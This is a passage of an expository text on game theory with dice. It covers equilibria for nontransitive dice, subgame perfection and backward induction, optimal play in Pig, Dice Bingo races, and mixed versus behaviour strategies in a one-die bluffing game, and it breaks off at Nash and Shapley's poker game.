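Hulko and Whitmeyer (2018), in *A Game of Nontransitive Dice*, studied a game in which the players can choose from many more dice. Each die has n equally likely faces, and each face has a whole number from 1 to n. Numbers can repeat, but the faces must average (n + 1)/2, which is the average of the standard die with every number once. For n = 4, this allows five dice:

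- 1, 2, 3, 4 (the standard die)
- 1, 1, 4, 4
- 2, 2, 2, 4
- 1, 3, 3, 3
- 2, 2, 3, 3

Two players choose their dice independently and roll them. The higher roll wins, and a fair coin settles ties.

Against the standard die, a roll of d is higher with probability (d − 1)/n and equal with probability 1/n. Counting a tie as half a win, its probability of winning is (d − ½)/n. This is linear in d, so here it is correct to replace the roll with its average:

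((n + 1)/2 − ½)/n = ½.

Every allowed die therefore wins exactly half the time against the standard die. So it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the standard die, although a weak one, since a player who deviates still wins half the time.

Hulko and Whitmeyer proved that this is the only pure equilibrium when n is at least 4. (When n is 3, a die with a 2 on every face ties with the standard die and with itself, so there are others.) Their proof shows how to beat any other die by changing two faces of the standard one. Raising a face from k to k + 1 turns its ties with the opponent's k's into wins and its losses to the opponent's (k + 1)'s into ties, so it gains more when more of the opponent's faces have one of those two numbers. Lowering a face from k + 1 to k loses the same amount.

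If the opponent's die isn't standard, its numbers are unevenly spread, so a player can raise one face where the gain is large and lower another where the loss is small. Against 1, 1, 4, 4, for example, raising the standard die's 1 to a 2 helps because the opponent has two 1s. Lowering the 3 to a 2 loses nothing because the opponent has no 2s or 3s. The new die, 2, 2, 2, 4, wins with probability 9/16.

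The uniqueness result covers only pure strategies, and Hulko and Whitmeyer leave open whether there are mixed equilibria as well. There is one for n = 4. Suppose a player picks one of the dice (1, 1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 3, 3), each with probability 1/3. Each number from 1 to 4 appears on three of the twelve faces, so the player is equally likely to roll each number. The mixture therefore performs exactly like the standard die, and it is an equilibrium for both players to use it.

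Dice A, B and C would be allowed in this game as nine-sided dice with each number on three faces. Each number from 1 to 9 appears on only one of the three dice. Picking one of them at random and rolling it is therefore the same as rolling a standard nine-sided die, which is why the one-third mixture can't be beaten. Even an opponent who could choose any allowed nine-sided die would win only half the time against the mixture.

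### Judging a choice before the roll

Suppose both players use the one-third mixture, and player 1 picks A and rolls a 2 while player 2 picks B and rolls an 8. Player 1 loses and may regret picking A, but the loss doesn't make the choice a mistake. A unilateral deviation changes one player's strategy for every possible result of the dice, so its gain is the average over all those results.

This game would have no equilibrium if an equilibrium had to leave no player with regrets after the roll. Whichever two dice the players pick, one player can lose a roll that they would have won with another die from their own set. A poor choice can also win. A player who picks A, knowing that the opponent has picked C, has an expected payoff 2/9 lower than with B but still wins four times in nine.

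In *Skill and Strategy in Games*, Dreef (2005) measures how far a game depends on luck. This matters legally in the Netherlands, where a casino needs a licence to offer a game of chance but anyone may offer a game of skill. Dreef measures the effect of strategy by comparing the expected results of beginners and advanced players. To measure the effect of chance, he compares the expected results of advanced players with what they could achieve if they knew the outcomes of the chance moves before choosing.

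In the game with dice A, B and C, suppose player 1 knows in advance how every die will land, while player 2 knows nothing and uses the one-third mixture. Player 1 would pick whichever of their own dice will land highest. The highest of the three rolls averages 7⅓. Player 2's roll is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, so a roll of m gives player 1 an expected payoff of

(m − 1)/9 − (9 − m)/9 = (2m − 10)/9.

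This is linear in m, so player 1's expected payoff is (2 × 7⅓ − 10)/9 = 14/27, or about 0.52. If player 1 doesn't know the rolls, no strategy has an expected payoff above 0 against the mixture. Knowing the rolls is therefore worth about 0.52, and a player who can't know them makes no error by failing to earn that amount.

### What a player sees before choosing

A player's plan can depend on a roll that the player sees before choosing. Suppose a player rolls an ordinary die, looks at the result and then either bets or passes. Passing gives 0. If the player bets, a dealer rolls another die, and the player wins 1 if the dealer's roll is lower, loses 1 if it is higher and gets 0 if the rolls are equal.

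The player has 64 plans but doesn't need to compare them all. After a roll of k, a bet has an expected payoff of

(k − 1)/6 − (6 − k)/6 = (2k − 7)/6.

The expected payoff from betting, given the roll, is negative for 1, 2 and 3 and positive for 4, 5 and 6. The best plan is therefore to bet only on 4, 5 and 6, which has an expected payoff of 1/6 × (1/6 + 3/6 + 5/6) = 1/4. Choosing the best action for each of the six possible rolls separately gives the plan that is best before the roll.

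This works in general. Keep the other players' strategies fixed, and suppose that a player makes one choice after an observation h. The expected payoff of a plan s is

u(s) = Σ P(h) · u(s(h) | h),

where P(h) is the probability of the observation, s(h) is the action that the plan prescribes after it, and u(s(h) | h) is the expected payoff of that action given what the player has observed. Each action in the plan affects only one term of the sum.

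A plan is optimal in advance exactly when it is optimal after every observation that has positive probability. If a plan prescribes an inferior action after some observation h with positive probability, correcting that action raises the expected payoff by P(h) times the improvement, so the plan wasn't optimal in advance. In the betting game, someone who passes on a 4 gives up 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 in expected payoff. Conversely, if the plan prescribes the best available action after every such observation, every term in the expected payoff is as large as it can be, and so is the sum.

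When a player moves several times, their earlier moves can affect what they observe later. The result still holds if the player remembers everything they have seen and done. The relevant observations are then those that can occur when the player follows the plan. After each one, the player has to compare all the ways of continuing, not just the next action.

An observation with probability zero adds nothing to a player's expected payoff, so a best response can prescribe any action after it, even a foolish one. This hardly matters with a fair die, because every face can come up. It matters more when the observation is another player's move, because the foolish action that would follow may be the only reason that player avoids the move.

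## Dice rolls that every player sees

In backgammon, the players take turns and both see every roll. A game has perfect information if players choose one at a time and always know every earlier move and roll. Such games are easier to solve, because the players can work backwards from the end. But they reveal a weakness of Nash equilibrium, which allows a player to plan a foolish action at any point that the game won't reach.

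### Empty threats

*Game Theory 6. Extensive Games* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019) gives a small example without dice. Player 1 chooses T or B. B ends the game, with a payoff of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. If player 1 chooses T, player 2 sees this and then chooses L or R.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

(T, R) and (B, L) are both equilibria. At (B, L), switching to T would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to 0, and player 2 gets 2 with either plan because B ends the game. But L is an empty threat, because if player 1 chose T, player 2 would give up a payoff of 1 by carrying it out.

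A die makes such threats easier to construct. Suppose the players roll a die in plain view after T, and player 2 then chooses L or R for the same payoffs as before. If player 2 plans to answer L on k of the six faces, player 1's expected payoff from T is

2 × (6 − k)/6,

which is no more than 1 when k is at least 3. Threatening L on just three faces is therefore enough to keep player 1 at B. Of player 2's 64 plans, 42 include at least three such threats, and each of them forms a Nash equilibrium with B. There is only one pure equilibrium in which player 1 chooses T, and in it player 2 plans R after every face.

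Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that starts at one node and includes everything that can follow it. With perfect information, every node where somebody moves starts a subgame. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. After T and a roll, the subgame is just player 2's choice between 0 and 1, so player 2 must choose R. This requirement eliminates all 42 equilibria with threats.

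The definition relies on the rolls being independent, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) point out in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*. If the die might be loaded, early rolls would be evidence about later ones, and a description of the subgame after them would leave out this evidence.

### Backward induction

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every finite game with perfect information has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. Such a game therefore always has a pure Nash equilibrium, which Matching Pennies, for example, does not. Kuhn's proof constructs the equilibrium by backward induction:

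1. Start with the nodes whose branches all end the game.
2. If a player moves at the node, choose the branch with the highest payoff for that player, and label the node with everyone's payoffs on that branch.
3. If chance moves there, label the node with everyone's expected payoffs.
4. Treat the labelled nodes as ends of the game, and repeat until the root has a label.

Two people can play one of Nebel and Mattmüller's examples with a die. Player 1 chooses A or B, and then somebody rolls the die. After A, the payoffs are (0, 6) if the roll is even and (2, 2) if it is odd. After B, player 2 chooses between (0, 3) and (2, 2) if the roll is 1 or 2, and between (4, 1) and (3, 3) if it is higher.

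Player 2 would choose (0, 3) after a low roll and (3, 3) after a high one. The label for B is therefore

1/3 × (0, 3) + 2/3 × (3, 3) = (2, 3),

and the label for A is (1, 4). Player 1 chooses B. If player 2 could promise (4, 1) after a high roll, B would be worth even more to player 1, but player 2 would have no reason to keep the promise.

Backward induction avoids listing complete plans. For example, a player with 69 billion plans for responding to a red die and a white die has to make only 36 comparisons. The tree can still be too large to work through, since its size grows exponentially with the number of moves.

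Osborne and Rubinstein apply Kuhn's theorem to chess. Chess is finite if a game ends in a draw once a position has occurred three times. In that case, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. Players usually can't force a win in a game with dice. But in every position of a finite two-player game of this kind in which one player must win, there is a probability of winning that the player to move can guarantee and the opponent can prevent them from exceeding.

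The theorem requires the players to move in turn. In Matching Pennies, neither player knows the other's choice when making their own, so there is no last decision to solve first.

#### Doubts about long games

Osborne and Rubinstein use the chain-store game to question subgame perfection. A store has branches in several cities and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. In each city, the store gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it enters and the store accepts it, and 0 if it enters and the store fights. Each competitor would most like to enter without a fight, and would rather stay out than enter and be fought.

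In the last city, fighting would only cost the store money, so it accepts the competitor. Nothing it does in the second-to-last city can change this, so it accepts the competitor there too, and so on back to the first city. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store never fights.

This seems reasonable for two cities, but less so for fifty. A competitor who has watched the store fight twenty others in a row must still expect it not to fight the next one. Osborne and Rubinstein think it more natural to expect another fight, especially if many cities remain. The general problem is that backward induction assumes the players will be rational in every subgame, even one that could only have been reached because somebody played irrationally.

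### Checking one decision at a time

Backward induction compares actions at a single node, but a player can deviate at many nodes at once. By the one-shot deviation principle, checking deviations at single nodes is still enough in a game with a finite horizon, meaning a limit on the number of moves. With perfect information, a profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain at any node by changing the action there and following the original strategy afterwards.

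One direction is immediate, since a change at a single node is itself a deviation. For the other direction, suppose no single change helps at any node and the game never lasts more than N moves. Take any deviation by one player in some subgame, with any number of changes.

At each node where the deviation changes the action at move N, it differs from the original strategy only in that one action, so restoring the original action doesn't lower the player's expected payoff. The latest remaining changes are then at move N − 1 or earlier, and the same argument applies to them. After at most N such steps, the player is back to the original strategy and the expected payoff has never fallen, so the deviation was no better than the original strategy.

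The argument still holds with dice rolls because the payoff at the start of the subgame is an average over everything that can follow, and raising the payoff at one node can't lower that average. The principle also completes Kuhn's proof, because backward induction picks an action at each node that no single change can improve on.

Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on one-person decisions. It carries over to games because a unilateral deviation leaves the other players' strategies fixed, so the deviating player faces a one-person problem. The principle can greatly reduce the number of deviations to check. For example, a player who makes ten choices between two actions has 1,023 alternative plans but only ten single changes to check.

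The check has to cover nodes that the strategy never reaches. Suppose a player can stop and receive 1, or continue. After continuing, stopping gives 0 and continuing again gives 2. A strategy of stopping at both nodes passes the check at the first, because changing only that choice would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. It fails at the second, where continuing would raise the payoff from 0 to 2.

### Games that can go on for ever

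If a game has no limit on its length, there may be no last change to restore first, and the principle can fail. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, give an example in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Player 1 makes the odd-numbered moves and player 2 the even-numbered ones. If player 1 stops at move n, both get −1/n. If player 2 stops at move n, both get 1/n. If nobody ever stops, both get 1.

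Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops, so the game ends at move 2 with ½ for each. Player 1 can't gain by stopping, because the payoff would be negative. If player 2 continues once and then stops at move 4, player 2's payoff falls to ¼, and waiting longer reduces it further. But player 2 could get 1 by never stopping. So the profile isn't a Nash equilibrium, even though neither player can gain by changing a single decision.

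The problem is that the payoff approaches 0 as player 2 waits longer before stopping, but jumps to 1 if player 2 never stops. Ray rules out such jumps by assuming that two plays have nearly equal payoffs if they are the same for long enough. A player who could gain from an endless deviation could then follow it for a long time, return to the original strategy and keep most of the gain. This shorter deviation involves only a finite number of changes, so the earlier argument applies. The assumption holds, for example, if the payoffs from each period are bounded and count for a fixed fraction less than those from the period before.

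Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove the principle under a weaker condition, which forbids only upward jumps like the one in their example. They need no such condition if each player moves only a finite number of times in each play. They also note that infinite games with chance moves may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, single-decision checks are enough when the probability that the game is still going after move N shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the players do. This is because decisions after move N can change a player's probability of winning by no more than the probability that the game is still going by then. Many dice games meet this condition because of the dice rolls.

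### Pig with a coin

Pig is a game of this kind. On each turn, a player rolls repeatedly to build up a turn total, and can bank it or risk it on another roll. Todd Neller and Clifton Presser introduced a simpler version, Piglet, that uses a coin. Heads adds a point to the turn total, and tails loses the total and ends the turn. After any heads, the player may end the turn by banking the total, which makes those points safe. A player must flip at least once per turn.

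If the first player to reach 2 points wins, backward induction has no last position to start from, because two tails in a row bring the game back to where it was. Instead, we can solve equations that relate each position's probability of winning to those of the other positions.

At 1–1, the player to move wins with heads, and with tails the opponent is in the same position. The probability w that the player to move wins therefore satisfies

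w = ½ + ½(1 − w),

so w = 2/3.

Next, let x be the probability of winning for a player to move who leads 1–0, and y the probability for a player to move who trails 0–1. The leader needs one heads, so x = ½ + ½(1 − y). If the trailing player gets heads and banks the point, the opponent moves at 1–1 and the trailing player wins with probability only 1/3. Flipping again wins immediately half the time, so it is better. The trailing player therefore needs two heads in a row, and

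y = ¼ + ¾(1 − x).

The solution is x = 4/5 and y = 2/5.

At 0–0, suppose both players plan to keep flipping until they win or get tails. The probability z that the first player wins satisfies z = ¼ + ¾(1 − z), which gives z = 4/7, or about 57 percent. To check this plan, consider a player who has one point in hand:

- Flipping wins at once with heads and passes the turn at 0–0 with tails, so it wins with probability ½ + ½ × 3/7 = 5/7.
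- Banking leaves the opponent to move while trailing 0–1. The opponent then wins with probability 2/5, so banking wins with probability 3/5.

Flipping is better, so the plan passes the check at 0–0. It passes everywhere else too, which makes it a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

It is not a Nash equilibrium for both players to bank at this point, because a player with one point in hand could raise the probability of winning from 3/5 to 11/15 by flipping just this once. If both players followed the plan, the first player would win with probability 8/15. Against an opponent who always flips, a first player who always banks the first point at 0–0 wins only 48 percent of the time.

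A player who cared only about points would be indifferent, because another flip turns one point into two or none, with an average of one. The difference comes entirely from what the opponent can do next.

Raising the goal to 3 makes banking better than flipping for a player with one point in hand at 0–0. The exact values in *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2018) imply that the player now wins with probability 7/11, or about 0.636, by banking and about 0.616 by flipping. If the opponent already has a point, flipping is still better, with a win probability of about 0.455 against 0.429 for banking. The first player wins with probability 6/11.

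Crocce and Mordecki solve such games in order of the points that the players still need. Banked points are safe, so the number of points a player needs never increases. For each pair of scores, the only two unknowns are one player's probability of winning when that player has the turn and when the opponent has it.

### Pig with a die

In full Pig, a roll of 2 to 6 adds that number to the turn total, and a roll of 1 loses the total and ends the turn. The first player to reach 100 wins. With k points in hand, the expected change in the turn total from another roll is

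(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − k/6 = (20 − k)/6.

A player therefore maximizes the expected score per turn, at about 8.14 points, by rolling while the turn total is below 20 and holding once it reaches 20 or more.

Holding at 20 isn't the best way to win. Neller and Presser were the first to find the best policy, in *Optimal Play of the Dice Game Pig* (2004). It depends on both players' scores as well as the turn total, and is much more complicated than a single threshold. If both players follow it, the first player wins 53.06 percent of the time. A first player who holds at 20 against an optimal opponent wins about 48 percent of the time.

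Going first matters less in a longer game. Crocce and Mordecki calculate that the first player wins 71 percent of the time with a goal of 10 and 51 percent with a goal of 1,000.

#### Why an optimal strategy exists

Neller and Presser considered only pure strategies that depend on the current position. In *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game*, Crocce and Mordecki (2018) proved that a player cannot do better by randomising or by taking account of how the game reached that position. Their proof uses a version with a goal of 200 in which a fair coin decides who starts.

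They first prove that the game ends with probability 1. Seventy sixes in a row would end it whatever the players did. The probability of this, γ = 1/6⁷⁰, is tiny but positive, so the probability that the game lasts through n successive stretches of 70 steps is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The rule that players must roll at least once per turn matters here, because otherwise they could both pass for ever.

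Next, take any guess at player 1's probability of winning from each position. Update the guess for each position by averaging the current guesses for the positions that could come next. If player 1 has a choice of actions, use the one with the highest average, and if player 2 does, use the one with the lowest. Repeating this update enough times brings any two sets of guesses closer together, because there is some chance that the game will have ended by then, in which case the original guesses no longer matter.

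The update therefore leaves exactly one set of values unchanged. These are the true values of the positions, and each player can guarantee them by always choosing the action that these values rank best. Because only one player chooses at a time, each can find the best action by a simple comparison, and neither needs to randomise. The two optimal strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If a coin toss decides who goes first, either player can guarantee a winning probability of at least one half.

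The solution specifies an action for about four million positions. Early in the game, it is close to the rule of holding at 20. It becomes riskier as the opponent's score rises, and once the opponent has at least 187 points, a player should never hold before reaching 200.

Crocce and Mordecki also compared this optimal strategy with one that John Haigh and Markus Roters had designed to reach the goal in the fewest turns on average. The optimal strategy won 52 percent of ten million simulated games. Haigh and Roters's strategy ignores the opponent's score, so it doesn't take extra risks when the opponent is about to win.

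#### Simple rules and weak opponents

The optimal strategy for Pig is too complicated for most people to memorise. In *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig* (2010), Neller and Presser looked for a simple policy that comes close to it and found a surprisingly good one that requires remembering only three whole numbers.

*Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (2022) solves a version in which players roll two dice and a double one wipes out their whole score. Because banked points can be lost, the positions can't be solved in order of points needed. The paper instead updates guesses repeatedly until they barely change. The first player wins 52.18 percent of the time under optimal play. The best fixed-threshold rule is to hold at 23, which wins 47.47 percent of games against the optimal strategy, averaged over going first and second.

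An optimal strategy guarantees at least a certain probability of winning against any opponent, and an opponent who plays badly can only raise that probability. But a player who knows exactly how the opponent will go wrong may be able to win even more often with a different strategy.

### Winning and speed in Dice Bingo

In Dice Bingo, players race to complete a line on a 3 × 3 board of dice sums. Everyone sees the rolls, but the players mark their squares at the same time.

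Hemmer and Ong begin with a single player who wants to finish quickly. Marks are permanent, so backward induction can start with the boards that have the most marked squares. If S is the set of marked squares, the expected number of rolls still needed is

V(S) = (1 + Σ p(v) · V(S after v)) / p_hit,

where v runs over the sums that match an unmarked square, p(v) is the probability of rolling v, and p_hit is the probability of rolling any of them. Dividing by p_hit accounts for the rolls that match nothing. If a sum appears in several unmarked squares, the player marks the one that leaves the lowest V.

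On a board with rows 6-7-6, 7-7-7 and 6-6-6, the fastest choice for a player who rolls a six first is to mark the middle square of the bottom row rather than a more obvious corner square.

A slower board can win more races than a faster one, partly because of shared rolls and partly because of the spread of finishing times. One of Hemmer and Ong's boards takes about 12.4 rolls on average and another 11.3, but the slower board wins 49 percent of their races and the faster one 42 percent. The standard deviation of finishing times is 7.5 rolls for the slower board and 5.3 for the faster one. Hemmer and Ong suggest that the slower board's unusually early finishes help it win.

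#### When the fastest choice can't win

Suppose player 2 needs only a 7 to complete a line. The dice show a 6, and player 1 can mark either of two sixes. Marking the first would leave player 1 also needing only a 7 to complete a line, while marking the second would leave player 1 needing only an 11.

A 7 has probability 6/36 and an 11 has probability 2/36, so the first line takes 6 more rolls on average and the second takes 18. Somebody playing alone should choose the first. But in the race, the 7 that completes player 1's line also completes player 2's, so the best possible result is a tie. With the second line, player 1 wins if an 11 comes up before a 7, which has probability

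2/(2 + 6) = 1/4.

This calculation considers only these lines. As Hemmer and Ong note, player 1 might still win on another line after either choice.

The slower line is better if only outright wins count. If a tie counted as half a win, the faster line would be worth ½ and the slower line only ¼, so the fastest choice would also be the best. The players' payoffs must therefore include a value for ties to determine which choice is a mistake.

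#### A position with no pure equilibrium

Hemmer and Ong also found a position in which the players have to randomise. Player 1's board has the rows 7-4-6, 9-7-8 and 6-9-5. The first three rolls are 2, 3 and 10. Player 1 has none of these numbers, while player 2 marks a square each time. The next roll is a 6, and each player has two sixes. Player 1 can mark the one at the top right (A) or the bottom left (B). Player 2 can mark the one at the top left (X) or the bottom right (Y).

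The table gives each player's probability of winning outright, with player 1's first. The rest is the probability of a tie.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.2005, 0.7296 | 0.1925, 0.7502 |
| **B** | 0.1700, 0.7484 | 0.1937, 0.7253 |

Player 2 is far ahead in every cell, but no cell is an equilibrium. At (A, X), player 2 would switch to Y. Player 1 would then switch to B, player 2 back to X, and player 1 back to A.

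To find the mixed equilibrium, let p be the probability that player 1 chooses A, and q the probability that player 2 chooses X. By the indifference condition, A and B must give player 1 the same probability of winning:

0.2005q + 0.1925(1 − q) = 0.1700q + 0.1937(1 − q).

Using the exact fractions instead of these rounded numbers, q is about 0.039. Player 2 must likewise be indifferent between X and Y:

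0.7296p + 0.7484(1 − p) = 0.7502p + 0.7253(1 − p).

This gives p ≈ 0.529. Player 1 therefore marks the top right square about 53 percent of the time, and player 2 marks the top left square about 4 percent of the time. Player 1 wins with probability 0.193 and player 2 with probability 0.738.

Player 2 plays X only 4 percent of the time because of player 1's payoffs. By choosing B instead of A, player 1 gains only about 0.001 against Y but loses about 0.03 against X, so even a slight chance of X cancels the advantage of B.

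This mixture also depends on the value of a tie. If a tie counted as half a win, the game would still have no pure equilibrium, but player 1 would choose A about 62 percent of the time and player 2 would choose X about 35 percent.

The players need to randomise only because they mark their boards at the same time. If player 2 could see player 1's mark first, player 2 would answer A with Y and B with X. Player 1 would then choose A and win with probability 0.1925.

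#### What the table leaves out

Hemmer and Ong calculated the probabilities in the table by assuming that, after this choice, both players always mark the square that would be fastest if they were playing alone. The mixture is therefore an equilibrium of the two-by-two game, but it may not be part of an equilibrium for the rest of the race. In the full game, a unilateral deviation can also change a player's later marks, and the example with the 7 and the 11 shows that a player who makes the fastest mark can lose a chance to win.

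The one-shot deviation principle, which also holds for simultaneous moves when every player sees all earlier moves, doesn't fill this gap. It lets a player check decisions one at a time, but every decision has to pass, and nobody has checked the later ones here.

A full solution would need equilibrium choices for every combination of marks on the two boards. There are up to 52,900 combinations in which neither player has won, though most can't be reached from the start. Because marks are permanent, backward induction could work from the fullest boards to the emptiest, solving a small simultaneous game wherever both players have a choice. Some of these games might have several equilibria, since the players' probabilities of winning don't add up to a constant when ties are possible. The value of an earlier position could then depend on which equilibrium the players expect later.

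## Dice rolls that only one player sees

In Dice Bingo, the players hide only the mark that each is about to make. Poker players also hide their cards, and in a bluffing game with dice, one player may know a roll that the other has to guess. Backward induction doesn't work in these games because a player facing a bet must decide whether to call without knowing if the bettor is strong, and the probability that the bettor is strong depends on how often they bluff.

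### Information sets

The player to move can't tell apart the positions in an information set, so those positions must all offer the same actions. Otherwise the player could rule out some of the positions by looking at the available actions. A game in which players move one at a time has perfect information when every information set contains a single position.

*Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) uses Kuhn poker as an example. Two players each put in 1 dollar, and a dealer gives each one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 either checks or bets another dollar. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet, and player 1 calls or folds after a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

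There are six possible deals. When player 1 holds the queen, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 has the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set. Player 1 has three information sets at the first move, one for each card, and three more after checking and facing a bet. If the dealer showed player 1 both cards, the tree would have the same branches and payoffs, but player 1 would have twelve information sets instead of six.

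### Behaviour strategies and perfect recall

A player using a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game. A player using a behaviour strategy picks an action at random at each information set, with separate probabilities and an independent draw each time. A player who rolls a die and then bets or folds has 64 plans, so a mixed strategy involves 64 probabilities. A behaviour strategy needs only six, the probability of betting after each face.

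Suppose a poker player uses a mixed strategy that opens the betting half the time, passes and later calls a quarter of the time, and passes and later folds a quarter of the time. The matching behaviour strategy is to pass with probability ½ and then call with probability ½. In general, the probability of action a at information set I is

(weight of the plans that allow I and choose a) / (weight of the plans that allow I),

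where a plan allows I if the player's own earlier actions under that plan don't make I impossible. If no plan in the mixture allows I, any probability will do, because the player will never get there.

This conversion always works if the player has perfect recall. Perfect recall means that the rules allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices" (Kuhn 1953, quoted in Foo and Schipper 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*). By Kuhn's equivalence theorem, every mixed strategy in such a game has a behaviour strategy that leads to every position with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

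Conversely, if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper credit Kuhn with both directions, and note that most textbooks prove only the first. In *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (1952), Thompson credits Kuhn with the first direction and proves the converse.

Thompson points out that a "player" who forgets may be a team whose members can't communicate. Suppose two partners sit in separate rooms and each shows heads or tails, while an opponent guesses a side. The partners win if their coins match and the opponent has guessed the other side. If they toss a coin together beforehand to decide which side both will show, they win half the time, whatever the opponent guesses.

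A behaviour strategy requires the two partners to randomise independently. If they show heads with probabilities p and r, they win with probability pr against a guess of tails and (1 − p)(1 − r) against a guess of heads. The smaller of these probabilities is at most ¼. The team lacks perfect recall because the second partner doesn't know what the first one did.

This game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Whatever behaviour strategies the partners use, the opponent has a reply that holds their chance of winning to ¼ or less. But against any strategy of the opponent's, the partners can win at least half the time by both showing the side the opponent guesses less often. A finite game with perfect recall always has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies because, by Kuhn's theorem, any equilibrium in mixed strategies can be converted into one.

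### A bluffing game with one die

Two players each stake 1. Player 1 rolls a die in secret, and a 5 or 6 counts as strong. Player 1 then either folds, losing the stake, or bets 1 more. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose the stake, or call by matching the bet. After a call, player 1 wins 2 with a strong roll and loses 2 with a weak one. The game is zero-sum.

After a strong roll, player 1 always bets, because player 1 gets at least 1 from betting and −1 from folding. Let b be the probability that player 1 bluffs (bets after a weak roll), and let c be the probability that player 2 calls.

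In equilibrium, player 2 can neither always call nor always fold. If player 2 always folded, player 1 would bluff with every weak roll, and player 2 would do better by calling. If player 2 always called, player 1 would never bluff, and player 2 would do better by folding. Player 2 must therefore be indifferent between calling and folding.

A third of all rolls are strong and lead to a bet, and two-thirds are weak and lead to a bet with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bettor is strong is

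(1/3) / (1/3 + 2b/3) = 1/(1 + 2b).

If s is this probability, calling gives player 2 an expected payoff of −2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 4s, and folding gives −1. These payoffs are equal when s = 3/4, so b = 1/6.

Player 1 bluffs with only some weak rolls, so player 1 must also be indifferent between folding and bluffing after a weak roll. Folding gives −1, and bluffing gives −2c + (1 − c) = 1 − 3c. These are equal when c = 2/3.

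In equilibrium, then, player 1 always bets with a strong roll and bluffs with 1/6 of weak ones, and player 2 calls two-thirds of the time. Player 1 expects 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 from a strong roll and −1 from a weak one, so the value of the game to player 1 is

1/3 × 5/3 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/9.

#### The same result from a table

Of player 1's 64 plans, the 48 that fold on a 5 or a 6 are strictly dominated. The other 16 differ only in which weak faces they bluff on. A plan that bluffs on k of the four weak faces has a payoff k/4 of the way from that of never bluffing to that of always bluffing, so two rows are enough. The entries are player 1's expected payoffs:

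| | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| **Always bluff** | −2/3 | 1 |
| **Never bluff** | 0 | −1/3 |

For example, if player 1 always bluffs (the top row) and player 2 calls, player 1 expects 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−2) = −2/3. If player 1 uses the top row with probability p, player 1 expects −2p/3 when player 2 calls and p − (1 − p)/3 when player 2 folds. Both equal −1/9 at p = 1/6. If player 2 calls with probability 2/3, both rows also give player 1 −1/9.

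With the mixed strategy in the table, the player chooses once between bluffing on all weak faces and bluffing on none, whereas with the behaviour strategy the player decides separately for each face. Since only one face comes up, the two strategies have the same effect, as Kuhn's theorem implies.

#### Checking the deviations

Each player's expected payoffs at the equilibrium, given what that player knows, are:

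| Situation | Bet or call | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has a 5 or 6 | 5/3 | −1 |
| Player 1 has a 1, 2, 3 or 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 2 faces a bet | −1 | −1 |

No action is better than the ones the players use, so no player can gain by deviating alone. Player 1 acts only once in each play, so checking each face of the die separately covers all 64 plans.

A bluff earns exactly what folding would, but bluffing raises what player 1 earns on strong rolls. If player 1 never bluffed and player 2 knew this, player 2 would fold to every bet. Strong rolls would then earn 1 instead of 5/3, and player 1's overall expected payoff would fall from −1/9 to −1/3.

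Only the total amount of bluffing matters, so other equilibria have the same value. For example, player 1 could bluff on a 1 with probability 2/3 and never on a 2, 3 or 4. With a nine-sided die on which 7, 8 and 9 are strong, player 1 could always bluff on a 1 and never on the other five weak faces. Player 1 would then bluff on exactly one-sixth of weak rolls without randomising, and player 2 still couldn't predict the bluff because the roll is hidden.

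#### What the secret is worth

Dreef notes that the value of knowing a chance move can depend on whether the opponent knows it too. The bluffing game has a different value to player 1 in each of four cases:

| | Player 2 sees the roll | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sees the roll** | −1/3 | −1/9 |
| **Player 1 doesn't** | −1 | −2/3 |

If both players see the roll, player 1 bets only when the roll is strong and player 2 always folds. If neither sees it, player 1 bets and player 2 calls. If only player 2 sees it, player 2 folds to a bet when the roll is strong and calls when it is weak, so player 1's expected payoff is −1 whether they bet or fold.

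Seeing the roll is worth 5/9 to player 1 if player 2 can't see it and 2/3 if player 2 can. It is worth more in the second case because player 1 does especially badly when only player 2 can see the roll. Dreef suggests that secret information may be worth more than shared information, but here it is worth less. Even so, once player 1 has seen the roll, keeping it secret from player 2 is worth 2/9.

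### Nash and Shapley's poker game

Nash applied equilibrium points to poker almost as soon as he defined them. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, he and Lloyd Shapley gave a fuller analysis of the three-player poker game from Nash's 1951 paper. They thought a non-cooperative concept suited the game because poker's customs forbid side payments and agreements before play.

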